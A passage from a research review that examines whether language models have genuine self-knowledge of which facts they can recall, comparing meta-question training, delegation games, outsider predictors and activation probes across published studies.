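The translated tests are a stronger check on wording, because Park and colleagues also translated the meta-question and the words for yes and no. A habit tied to the English phrase "Do you know" shouldn't carry over to these tests, and the gains are smaller. But the trained 1.5B model answered only 5.9% of questions correctly in Chinese, 2.0% in Korean and 8.2% in Spanish. In a test of 1,000 Korean questions, its hit rate would depend on about 20 correct answers. By the same calculation as before, it said yes to nearly all the questions in Chinese, 67% in Spanish and 36% in Korean, which doesn't follow its accuracy.

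The trained models still score low on ARC-Challenge. Park and colleagues note that someone may only find out whether they can solve a reasoning problem by trying, so answering yes or no beforehand is a different kind of judgment from saying whether they know a stored fact. The small gains are evidence of transfer, but the models could also have achieved them by answering no to questions that look hard.

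### Training that improves one kind of report and not another

*R-Tuning* is a contrary case. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had a pretrained model answer each question in a training set, then fine-tuned it on the correct answers, adding "I am sure" where the model had been right and "I am unsure" where it had been wrong. At test time, the model first answers a question and then completes a statement about whether it is sure.

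Zhang and colleagues scored R-Tuning by average precision, which ranks a model's answers by confidence and is high when the right ones come first. The score also rises when the model gets more answers right, whatever its confidence. On familiar topics from ParaRel, a collection of factual questions, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 93.6% with R-Tuning and 93.3% with ordinary fine-tuning, which included no statements about being sure. But R-Tuning did better than ordinary fine-tuning on a new dataset after training on five others, and Zhang and colleagues call the ability to refuse a "meta-skill" that carries over between tasks.

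R-Tuning trains a model to judge an answer it has just given. In Park and colleagues' replication, it raised average precision but pushed d′type2 below zero, which suggests that this skill doesn't extend to meta-questions. The two tests differ in more than wording, because a meta-question requires a prediction before the model has answered.

The negative score needs some caution, however, because the published figures imply that the R-Tuned model said yes to only about 0.4% of the meta-questions. Out of 10,000 questions, it would say yes to about five that it gets right and 38 that it gets wrong, so a few different replies could change the sign of the score. The replication still shows that a model can do very well at its trained form of self-report while giving the same reply to almost every meta-question. A graded confidence score could show whether the model still had useful information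 that its yes-or-no replies didn't express.

*Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar limit with two larger models, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth sampled several answers to each training question and measured how often the model repeated its most common answer. They used this consistency to build two training tasks. In one, the model answered a question and gave a numerical confidence. In the other, it saw two questions and chose the one it was more likely to answer correctly.

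They then tested the models on subjects that weren't in the training data. The table gives the AUROC of GPT-4.1-mini's numerical confidence.

| New subject | Before training | Trained on ratings | Trained on comparisons | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Medicine (MetaMedQA) | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Law (LegalBench) | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

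Training on ratings improved ratings on new subjects, but training on comparisons didn't. Training on ratings also didn't reliably improve comparisons. Training on both helped GPT-4.1-mini with both tasks. Llama improved at ratings too, but did worse at comparisons than when it was trained on comparisons alone.

Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the models learn rating and comparing as separate routines rather than as two uses of one signal. This doesn't favor template exposure over self-access, because a model could use either a general sense of which questions are hard or access to its own knowledge for both tasks. The result shows that a model with either kind of information still has to learn to use it in each kind of reply.

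### Choosing whether to answer or delegate

A test can avoid self-reports altogether by giving the model a decision that depends on what it knows. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted this idea from research on animals, which can show uncertainty by skipping a difficult trial. His Delegate Game works as follows:

1. The model answers a set of questions in a baseline test, which shows which ones it gets right.
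2. It then sees a record of 50 other questions, with feedback on how a teammate did.
3. For each new question from the baseline set, it either answers or passes the question to the teammate. The goal is to maximize the number of questions the team gets right.

A model that can tell what it knows should keep the questions it got right at baseline and delegate those it got wrong to its teammate. It doesn't have to state its confidence, and the teammate's record gives it a reason to compare its own abilities with the teammate's.

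Ackerman tested 17 models or model settings from six companies, all released between February 2024 and August 2025. The questions were either obscure facts or graduate-level science problems, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version. As controls for cues in the question, he used its topic, length, share of non-alphabetic characters and, depending on the dataset, the type of answer or a human rating of difficulty. For models whose token probabilities were available, he also asked what percentage of college-educated people would get the question right and used the estimate as another control.

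He then measured the partial correlation between baseline correctness and the decision to answer, which is what remains of the correlation after accounting for these controls. A value of 0 means no remaining relationship and 1 a perfect one. Many models scored significantly above zero, and newer ones tended to score higher, but the highest value was 0.3. Scores did not differ significantly between factual and reasoning questions.

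Correctness is a rough measure of confidence, since a model can be confident but wrong. So where possible, Ackerman also used entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the answer options. The partial correlation between entropy and the decision reached almost 0.5 for the best model. In both analyses, cues in the question often predicted the decision as well as the model's correctness or entropy did, or better. Some cues misled the models. For example, several models delegated more when a factual question asked for a number, although they did better than average on those questions.

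The practical benefit was small. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's accuracy above what the better teammate would have achieved alone, by 5.4 points on one question set and 8.6 on another. Ackerman's interim report on the game, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?*, adds that models tended to be overconfident on reasoning questions, keeping too many questions they had got wrong, especially in the short-answer version. It suggests that models may be more cautious on factual questions because the ones they get wrong often contain unfamiliar names. If so, cue familiarity would explain some of the difference between the two kinds of question.

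Ackerman also compared the game with direct self-reports by asking models how confident they were of getting each question right. In most cases, these ratings followed cues in the question more closely than the delegation decisions did, and followed entropy less closely. This matters for meta-questions because it suggests that asking a model about its knowledge encourages it to give an answer that the question makes plausible. Having the model decide whether to delegate seems to reduce this tendency but not remove it.

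One objection to the game is that possible answers compete with the option to delegate to be the model's next token, so a strong answer could win without the model assessing anything. Ackerman therefore had some models choose only whether to answer or delegate, and showed them the question again if they chose to answer. The relationship with entropy weakened but generally remained.

His second experiment, the Second Chance Game, requires information that a rule about difficulty can't provide. The model sees a question from the baseline test, along with a message that its earlier answer was wrong, and has to give a different answer. It doesn't see the earlier answer, so it has to work out what it would have said. In a comparison prompt, the model reads only that its earlier answer was lost. Many models changed their answer more often when told it was wrong than when told it was lost, but the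 increase was at most about half what it should have been.

Ackerman tested whether choosing at random, choosing implausible options or adding noise could explain the result. For GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, none of these strategies could explain it on both multiple-choice sets. But many readers might be drawn to the same answer as the model, so predicting that answer doesn't necessarily require self-access.

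### Changing what the model knows and keeping the question

Changing a question's format doesn't change how famous its subject is. *Swan Lake* is a well-known ballet whether the question is in English or Spanish, offers an "I don't know" option, or lets the model delegate. A model that answers yes for famous subjects can apply the same rule each time, so it would still distinguish questions it can answer from those it can't. The transfer results are evidence against memorized pairs and habits tied to one prompt, but not against a general rule about fame or difficulty.

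Such a rule can also produce scores similar to those Park and colleagues found in other languages. Suppose half the questions are about famous subjects and half are about obscure ones, and a model gets 12% of the first half and 4% of the second half right, for an overall accuracy of 8%. If it answers yes only for the famous subjects, its hit rate is 75%, its false alarm rate is about 48%, and its d′type2 is 0.73. The trained 1.5B model scored 0.63 in Spanish at about the same accuracy.

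Ackerman's controls address this problem more directly, but they rely on a coarse measure of difficulty, a model's estimate of what college-educated people know. Two questions in the same range of estimates can still differ in how hard they are for any language model. Ackerman acknowledges that it's hard to be certain the controls remove every cue.

MKQA contains the same questions in each language, so researchers could extend the test with little extra work by selecting questions that a model answers correctly in English but not in Spanish, or the reverse. A model that applies a rule about the subject's fame should give the same yes or no in both languages, while a model with self-access should say yes only in the language in which it can answer. However, a name may be more familiar to the model in one language than in the other, so cue familiarity could also produce this difference.

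A stronger design would change what the model knows and keep the questions identical. Researchers could make two copies of one model and teach each copy a different half of a set of invented facts. The training data for both copies would mention the same people and places equally often and include the same quiz sheets, with questions but no answers. The researchers would then train both copies on ordinary trivia with one kind of meta-question, and test them on all the invented facts using that meta-question, a translation of it, an "I don't know" option and the Delegate Game.

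If the copies follow a general rule about questions, they should give the same replies, because they see the same questions. If they have self-access, each should claim to know, or keep for itself, more of the facts it learned. If the copies differ only when they answer the trained meta-question, the training has linked their knowledge to one kind of reply. If they differ in every format, the link is more general. The ESMA-trained model seems to have said no to nearly every question about the fiction, so researchers should compare graded confidence as well as yes-or-no answers.

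## Whether an outsider can predict what the model knows equally well

A rule about fame or difficulty needs only the question, so it still works when the wording, language or task changes. Anyone else who reads the question can apply it too. A more direct test is therefore to have an outsider predict the model's successes. The outsider is a second predictor that reads the same questions but has no access to the model. It usually learns from a list of questions that the model got right and wrong. That list is information about the model, but any observer could collect it. If the outsider then predicts new successes as well as the model does, the model's predictions give no evidence of self-access.

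Even if an outsider predicts what the model knows as well as the model does, the model may still have self-access, since it could be checking its memory on questions where anyone would guess that it knows the answer. The comparison is informative only on questions where it's hard to guess from outside whether the model knows the answer.

If the model predicts what it knows better than the outsider does, the reason may be that the outsider understands the questions less well. An outsider that can't tell a famous composer from an obscure one will predict less accurately than a model that can, even if the model judges only by how famous the composer is. The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of outsider.

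### An outsider with almost no knowledge

In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) trained a small network to predict from Llama 3 8B's activations, before the model answered, whether its answer would be right. They point out that such a probe can use both question-side information, such as the topic, and model-side information, such as whether the model stored the fact.

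To measure the question-side part, they trained a second network on the output of sBERT, a text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters. sBERT turns a sentence into a list of numbers that summarizes its meaning. It can distinguish a history question from a sports question, but it's too small to know many answers. The score of this outsider is the approximate question-side effect, or AQE, and subtracting it gives an estimate of the model-side part:

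$$\text{model-side part} \approx \text{AUROC}_{\text{probe on the model}} - \text{AQE}$$

An AQE of 0.5 would mean that the question gives nothing away. On all six datasets they tried, it was between 0.67 and 0.83.

Seo and colleagues trace these scores to several shortcuts:

- **Topic.** If a model is strong in science and weak in history, a predictor can say yes to science and no to history. It will then be wrong about Abraham Lincoln if the model happens to know about him.
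- **Question type.** Llama 3 8B got 73% of the yes-or-no questions in Mintaka right but only 40% of those that asked for a number. (Mintaka is a set of questions written by crowd workers.)
- **Incomplete answer keys.** ParaRel asks for Daniel Bernoulli's field of work and accepts only "physics", although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. A predictor can learn that questions about fields of work often end in a "wrong" mark, which says little about what the model knows.

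Some tests of self-knowledge can be answered from the question alone. The SelfAware dataset tests whether models can recognize unanswerable questions, such as "Do you like to go to the mountains?" The correct label for each question is the same for every model, regardless of what the model knows, so a careful reader could get a perfect score without any self-knowledge.

Seo and colleagues then reduced the shortcuts. They removed yes-or-no and numerical questions from Mintaka. They also removed questions that compare two given options from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions typically combine two facts. For ParaRel, Mintaka and Explain (a set of requests to explain a person, place or event), they trained on some subject areas and tested on others. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3 8B, with differences calculated before rounding.

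| Dataset | Outsider (AQE) | Probe on the model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mintaka | 0.667 | 0.771 | 0.104 |
| Mintaka, fewer shortcuts | 0.616 | 0.728 | 0.112 |
| HotpotQA | 0.684 | 0.806 | 0.122 |
| HotpotQA, fewer shortcuts | 0.554 | 0.732 | 0.178 |
| ParaRel | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.062 |
| ParaRel, fewer shortcuts | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.128 |
| Explain | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.153 |
| Explain, fewer shortcuts | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.067 |

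(For the original Mintaka, the paper prints a difference of 0.085, which doesn't match its own two scores. It also gives a second value for the HotpotQA outsider, 0.701.)

Both predictors do worse when the questions contain fewer shortcuts, so much of the probe's success on the original datasets came from the questions. Seo and colleagues also conclude that the part that comes from the model grows when the shortcuts are weaker. It does grow on HotpotQA and ParaRel, but it hardly changes on Mintaka and shrinks on Explain.

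Even where the difference grows, the subtraction may mislead, because it assumes that the two parts add up. AUROCs don't add. Take two independent signals that each reach 0.76 alone. Under the bell-curve assumptions behind d′type2, they reach 0.84 together, so subtraction credits the second signal with only 0.08, although alone it beats chance by 0.26. The better the outsider does, the less room remains for the model-side signal to show. Under these assumptions, it's the squared normal scores that add:

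$$z_{\text{probe}}^2 = z_{\text{question}}^2 + z_{\text{model}}^2, \qquad z = \Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})$$

On ParaRel, this formula gives the model-side signal an AUROC of 0.78 in the original version and 0.69 in the version with fewer shortcuts. The signal gets weaker, whereas the subtraction shows it doubling. However, the formula assumes the signals are independent, which is unlikely. A model stores more facts about famous subjects, so part of what it could read from its own state is also evident from the question.

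sBERT's small size causes an error in the other direction. It probably fails to recognize many names that a well-read outsider would know, so the subtraction attributes to the model information that was in the question. The differences in the table are therefore neither upper nor lower limits on the model-side part.

Another of their results depends less on the subtraction. Seo and colleagues told the model to answer in one word and averaged the probabilities of the leading candidates for the first token. On ParaRel, this average reached an AUROC of 0.69 in the original version and 0.73 on new subject areas, while the probe fell from 0.89 to 0.70. A single number can encode little about the topic, so it may mostly reflect how strongly the model recalls an answer. A model with self-access could use the same quantity to answer a meta-question, though this experiment doesn't test whether it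 does.

### A rival model as the outsider

A stronger test replaces sBERT with an outsider trained on as much text as the model. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict their own and each other's success on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. In one version, the predictor was given only the question and the model's name, and answered yes or no to whether that model would get the question right. This is close to a meta-question, except that the predictor had trained on thousands of examples.

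Llama and Qwen were about equally good at predicting Llama's successes, and also at predicting Qwen's. Xiao and colleagues give accuracies of 77.6% for Llama predicting its own successes and 78.2% for Qwen predicting Llama's. If Llama had an internal sense of its own knowledge that Qwen couldn't access, and had learned to use it, Llama should have predicted its own successes more accurately than Qwen did.

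These accuracies are weaker evidence than they seem. Llama3-70B gets 78.3% of MMLU questions right, so a predictor that always predicted a correct answer would do about as well as either model. The two scores could be equal because neither model learned much about individual questions. AUROC would be a better measure. Another problem is that neither model can predict lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions.

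Other results in the study are better evidence that models largely succeed on the same questions. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the combined records of eight models. Given only the question, it predicted success about two percentage points more accurately than versions trained on one model's record. Other models' records would not help if each model succeeded on a separate set of questions, but the combined version also had more training examples.

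When the predictor could also see the model's answer, the combined version did well even on Phi-3-mini, which it had never trained on. Its AUROC was 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own record. But a predictor that sees an answer can check it against its own knowledge. Xiao and colleagues say this is why Qwen2.5-72B, the stronger of the two large models, judged Llama's answers better than Llama did. Such results are about judging claims, like P(True), and provide little evidence about whether a model can predict its own success.

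Xiao and colleagues conclude that estimating confidence is a skill learned from records of success and shared across models, rather than a product of introspection. That may be right for most questions, but an average over all questions can hide a small amount of private information, which their comparison could not detect.

### Questions that only one of two models gets right

Suppose Qwen and Llama are both right or both wrong on 80% of questions. Someone who knew which questions Llama gets right, and nothing about Qwen, could predict Qwen correctly 80% of the time by assuming its results match Llama's. An outsider with any sense of its own knowledge can therefore appear to know about the other model.

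In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue that this hid private information in earlier comparisons. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B on three sets of factual questions and two sets of math problems. The models agreed in this sense on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the math problems. The researchers trained linear probes to predict each model's successes, some from its own activations at the end of the question and others from another model's activations. On the full test sets, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. Gemma's activations gave the best predictions overall, even for the other two models' successes.

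They then tested the same probes only on questions that one of the two models got right and the other got wrong. Kadavath and colleagues had likewise compared P(IK) on questions that only model A or only model B could answer. The table shows how much higher the AUROC was with a model's own activations than with the best outsider's, averaged over layers. It includes Qwen3 32B, a larger model that Ashuach and colleagues added as a check.

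| Model predicted | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.023 | +0.034 | +0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.032 | +0.018 | +0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.016 | +0.015 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.000 | +0.022 | +0.015 | −0.009 |

Nine of the twelve differences on factual questions are statistically significant, and the three exceptions are all in Mintaka. On math problems, the model's own activations had no advantage. In one math set, GSM1K, the outsiders often did better, though each pair of smaller models disagreed on only 142 to 216 of its problems.

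Ashuach and colleagues describe the factual advantage as about 5%. This isn't five points of AUROC. It's the share of the outsider's distance from a perfect score that the model's own activations make up:

$$\frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{own}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{outsider}}}{1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{outsider}}}$$

#### Why fame can't explain the gap

Consider all questions at one level of fame. Model A gets a share a of them right, model B gets a share b right, and both are right on a share c. Then

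$$P(\text{only A right}) = a - c, \qquad P(\text{only B right}) = b - c$$

If the models are equally accurate at this level of fame, the two shares are equal. For example, both models might correctly answer 80% of the questions about famous subjects and 20% of those about obscure ones. When they disagree, each would be right half the time, whether the subject is famous or obscure, so fame wouldn't help predict which model is right.

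Real models are not so evenly matched. A might be better at sports and B at geography, so the topic would help predict which of them is right. But both probes were trained on A's record and could detect the topic, so it should help them equally. A gap appears only if one set of activations contains something the other lacks. Such a gap is unlikely to come from the outsiders' activations representing the questions less well, because on the full test sets they predicted about as well as the model's own activations, and sometimes better.

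Either retrieval or cue familiarity could produce the gap, though. As with Kadavath and colleagues' models A and B, a name may have been more common in one model's training text than in the other's.

Ashuach and colleagues also tested how much names matter by reducing each question to its names and nouns, in the form "This text discusses...", and training probes on the model's activations for that sentence. On factual questions, these probes kept 54% to 75% of the original probes' advantage over chance. But this test measured familiarity's share of the full score, not its share of the gap on disagreements. Repeating it on the disagreements would show whether that gap also remains when the question is reduced to names and nouns.

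The gap is near zero in a model's early layers and becomes reliable from about a quarter to two fifths of the way through. Ashuach and colleagues see this as a sign that the model retrieves facts step by step, but a sense that a name is familiar could also take several layers to form. They suggest that the math result arises because a problem's difficulty lies in its structure, which any model can detect.

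#### What the low scores mean

The scores can also be calculated from the differences and percentages that Ashuach and colleagues publish. On factual questions, probes on the three smaller models' own activations reach an AUROC of only about 0.50 to 0.57. Given one question that only Llama can answer and one that only Qwen can, a probe on Llama would pick the one Llama can answer at most about 57 times in 100. Under the equal-width assumption, an AUROC of 0.55 corresponds to a d′type2 of about 0.18, which is lower than the values for all but one of the unmodified models that Park and colleagues tested.

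Scores on these questions were bound to be low, because selecting questions for disagreement removes most of what makes success predictable. Averaging over layers lowers the scores further, because it includes early layers where there is no gap. At the best layer, the advantage for the three smaller models rises to between 0.030 and 0.081, but their own scores stay below about 0.59.

In some cases the gap comes from the outsider's failure. In the published figures for Gemma on HotpotQA, the best outsider scored about 0.48 and Gemma's own activations about 0.50, which is chance. This could happen because an outsider's activations reflect whether the outsider itself can answer. That helps predict the other model's correctness on the full test set, but it misleads on the disagreements, where the other model is wrong whenever the outsider is right. If so, the gap is evidence of private information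 in the outsider's activations rather than in Gemma's.

A more neutral outsider would be a third model, tested on questions where the first two disagree. Its sense of its own knowledge would have no built-in reason to be misleading. The comparison would also help address an objection that Ashuach and colleagues discuss, that the gap might arise because questions that produce disagreement are unusually hard. They reply that difficulty should lower both probes' scores equally, whereas the outsiders' scores fall further. But this would also happen if the outsiders' own knowledge misleads them on these questions.

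Even with these doubts, the study is the best evidence among these comparisons that models have some private information about which facts they can recall. It also suggests that the amount is small, because for a typical question, the performance of similar models predicts what a model knows nearly as well as its own activations do.

### Predicting what a model will do

The gap between self and outsider is much larger when the task isn't about truth. Binder and colleagues define introspection to exclude whatever a stronger model could infer from the training data. They tested for it by asking models about their own behavior in hypothetical situations. A model might have to give the second character of its reply to a prompt, or say whether the reply would be an even number, without first writing the reply.

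Binder and colleagues fine-tuned each model on up to 30,000 examples of its own behavior and a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behavior. They then tested both on kinds of prompts that neither had trained on:

| Model predicted | Predicting itself | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B (other model: GPT-4o) | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o (other model: Llama 3.1 70B) | 49.4% | 36.6% |

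Llama beats GPT-4o by 17 points at predicting Llama's behavior, although GPT-4o is the more capable model. More examples didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy leveled off at 35.2%. When Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behavior with further fine-tuning, it predicted its new behavior correctly 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7% of the time, without any new training on hypothetical questions.

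One suggested explanation for a model's advantage in predicting itself is that it simulates its own reply. The hypothetical question contains the original prompt, so the model can compute what it would have said and then report the reply's second character. This would explain why the models failed on questions about long replies, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. Llama's advantage over GPT-4o also disappeared when the task was to predict whether Llama would change its answer under pressure from a user. Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

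Simulation helps less with a meta-question. A model could work out that it would say "Chicago" when asked where Barack Obama was born, but whether that answer is correct depends on the world, and Binder and colleagues note that the model has no direct access to that. At most, it can use a signal that correlates with being right, such as the answer's probability. They propose this as a possible mechanism for a model to know what it knows.

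A model's advantage over an outsider also depends on what is being predicted. A model's exact words are partly arbitrary, so another model has little chance of guessing them. Correct answers are the same for all models, and models trained on similar text tend to learn the same ones. A model could therefore have a large advantage in predicting the second character of its own response, but a smaller one in predicting whether it will answer correctly.

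Other results on self-prediction are mixed. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* accepts that models predict themselves better than other models can, and attributes this to a model's access to its own learned concepts, but denies that it shows models are aware of their own processing. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Song and colleagues on whether sentences are grammatical. A model's stated judgments matched its own probabilities for the sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

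#### Self-descriptions that fit any model

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 models to predict their own behavior without first giving them the training that Binder and colleagues used in their main experiment. The nine tests covered topics such as bias, lying under pressure and capability. Each test had many conditions, such as the subjects of an exam, and the models predicted how often they would behave a given way in each condition. The table shows the correlation between predicted and measured rates, averaged over all nine tests and for capability alone.

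| Source of the prediction | All tests | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a description | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| The model about itself, shown the exact questions | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| The model about capable AI agents in general, shown the questions | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Other models about themselves, shown the questions | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 | 0.83 |

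When models saw the exact questions, their answers about AI agents in general predicted their behavior about as well as their answers about themselves. What other models said about themselves predicted a model's behavior better than its own answers did. Blandfort and Pawar detected no improvement in recent large models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), although their estimate is too uncertain to exclude a small one. They conclude that models have a general theory of how AI assistants behave, perhaps learned from text about AI assistants. If so, pretraining explains these self-descriptions much as template exposure explains answers to meta-questions.

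Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation in capability was specific to one model, compared with up to 97% in tests of how models follow rules when acting as agents. In predicting capability, even a model with perfect access to itself would therefore have had little advantage over an outsider who knew which subjects are hard for all models.

However, the 4% figure is for whole subjects, while meta-questions are about single facts. Two models that each get 70 out of 100 history questions right have the same history score, but they could disagree on as many as 60 of those questions. The 4% figure is therefore compatible with the roughly 20% disagreement that Ashuach and colleagues found on individual facts. But it does suggest that a broad question such as "Are you good at history?" is a poor test of self-access.

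Models also predicted higher scores on the capability test when they were named than when the prediction was about AI agents in general. On meta-questions, this kind of bias would only lower the cut-off for saying yes.

### From private information to a yes or no

A probe can use private information in a model's activations, but the model may not use that information when it answers a meta-question. None of these studies compares an unmodified model's yes-or-no answers with an outsider's on facts that only one of them can recall. One way to test this would be to ask Llama and Qwen the same meta-questions in separate conversations. If each model answered yes more often for facts that only it knows than for facts that only the other knows, a shared rule about fame couldn't explain both patterns.

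Such a test would need many questions. With an AUROC of 0.55 and a disagreement rate of 20%, 1,000 questions would leave only about 200 disagreements, and the standard error would be about 0.04, almost as large as the effect (0.05 above chance). With 10,000 questions, the standard error would be about 0.013. Finding no difference in a small test is therefore only weak evidence that there is none.

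Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) show in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a model's use of information in the prompt can easily be mistaken for access to its internal state. They reexamined an experiment in which a model is given a statement that contradicts a fact it has stored. The original researchers measured how strongly the model's activations favored the stored answer or the false one, sorted the results into three groups, and had the model predict the group from examples. Because the groups were based on the model's activations, predicting them correctly seemed to require access to those activations.

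Singh and colleagues gave the same task to classifiers that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", in the form they have before the model's first layer processes them. Across two models and two measures, these classifiers were right 50% to 57% of the time, compared with 42% to 54% for the models. The comparison was uneven, because the classifiers learned from up to 450 examples and the models from 30. Still, the classifiers' accuracy shows that much of the answer can be predicted from the names alone, even when researchers have taken the correct labels from inside the model.

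They add that beating an outsider isn't enough for introspection in their strong sense, which also requires the model to represent its own states as such. Every task a language model performs uses its internal states. A model uses its activations to classify a film review as positive, for example, but nobody would call this introspection. On this view, Binder and colleagues' models have privileged access but may only be running their usual computation and reporting a property of the result.

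Self-access as defined for meta-questions is less demanding. A model could have it by following a fixed rule of saying yes whenever its leading answer is probable enough, even if nothing inside the model represented that probability as being about itself. An outsider test can detect this kind of self-access, but it can't show whether the model meets the stricter condition. Singh and colleagues think showing this would ultimately require evidence about how the model is organized inside.
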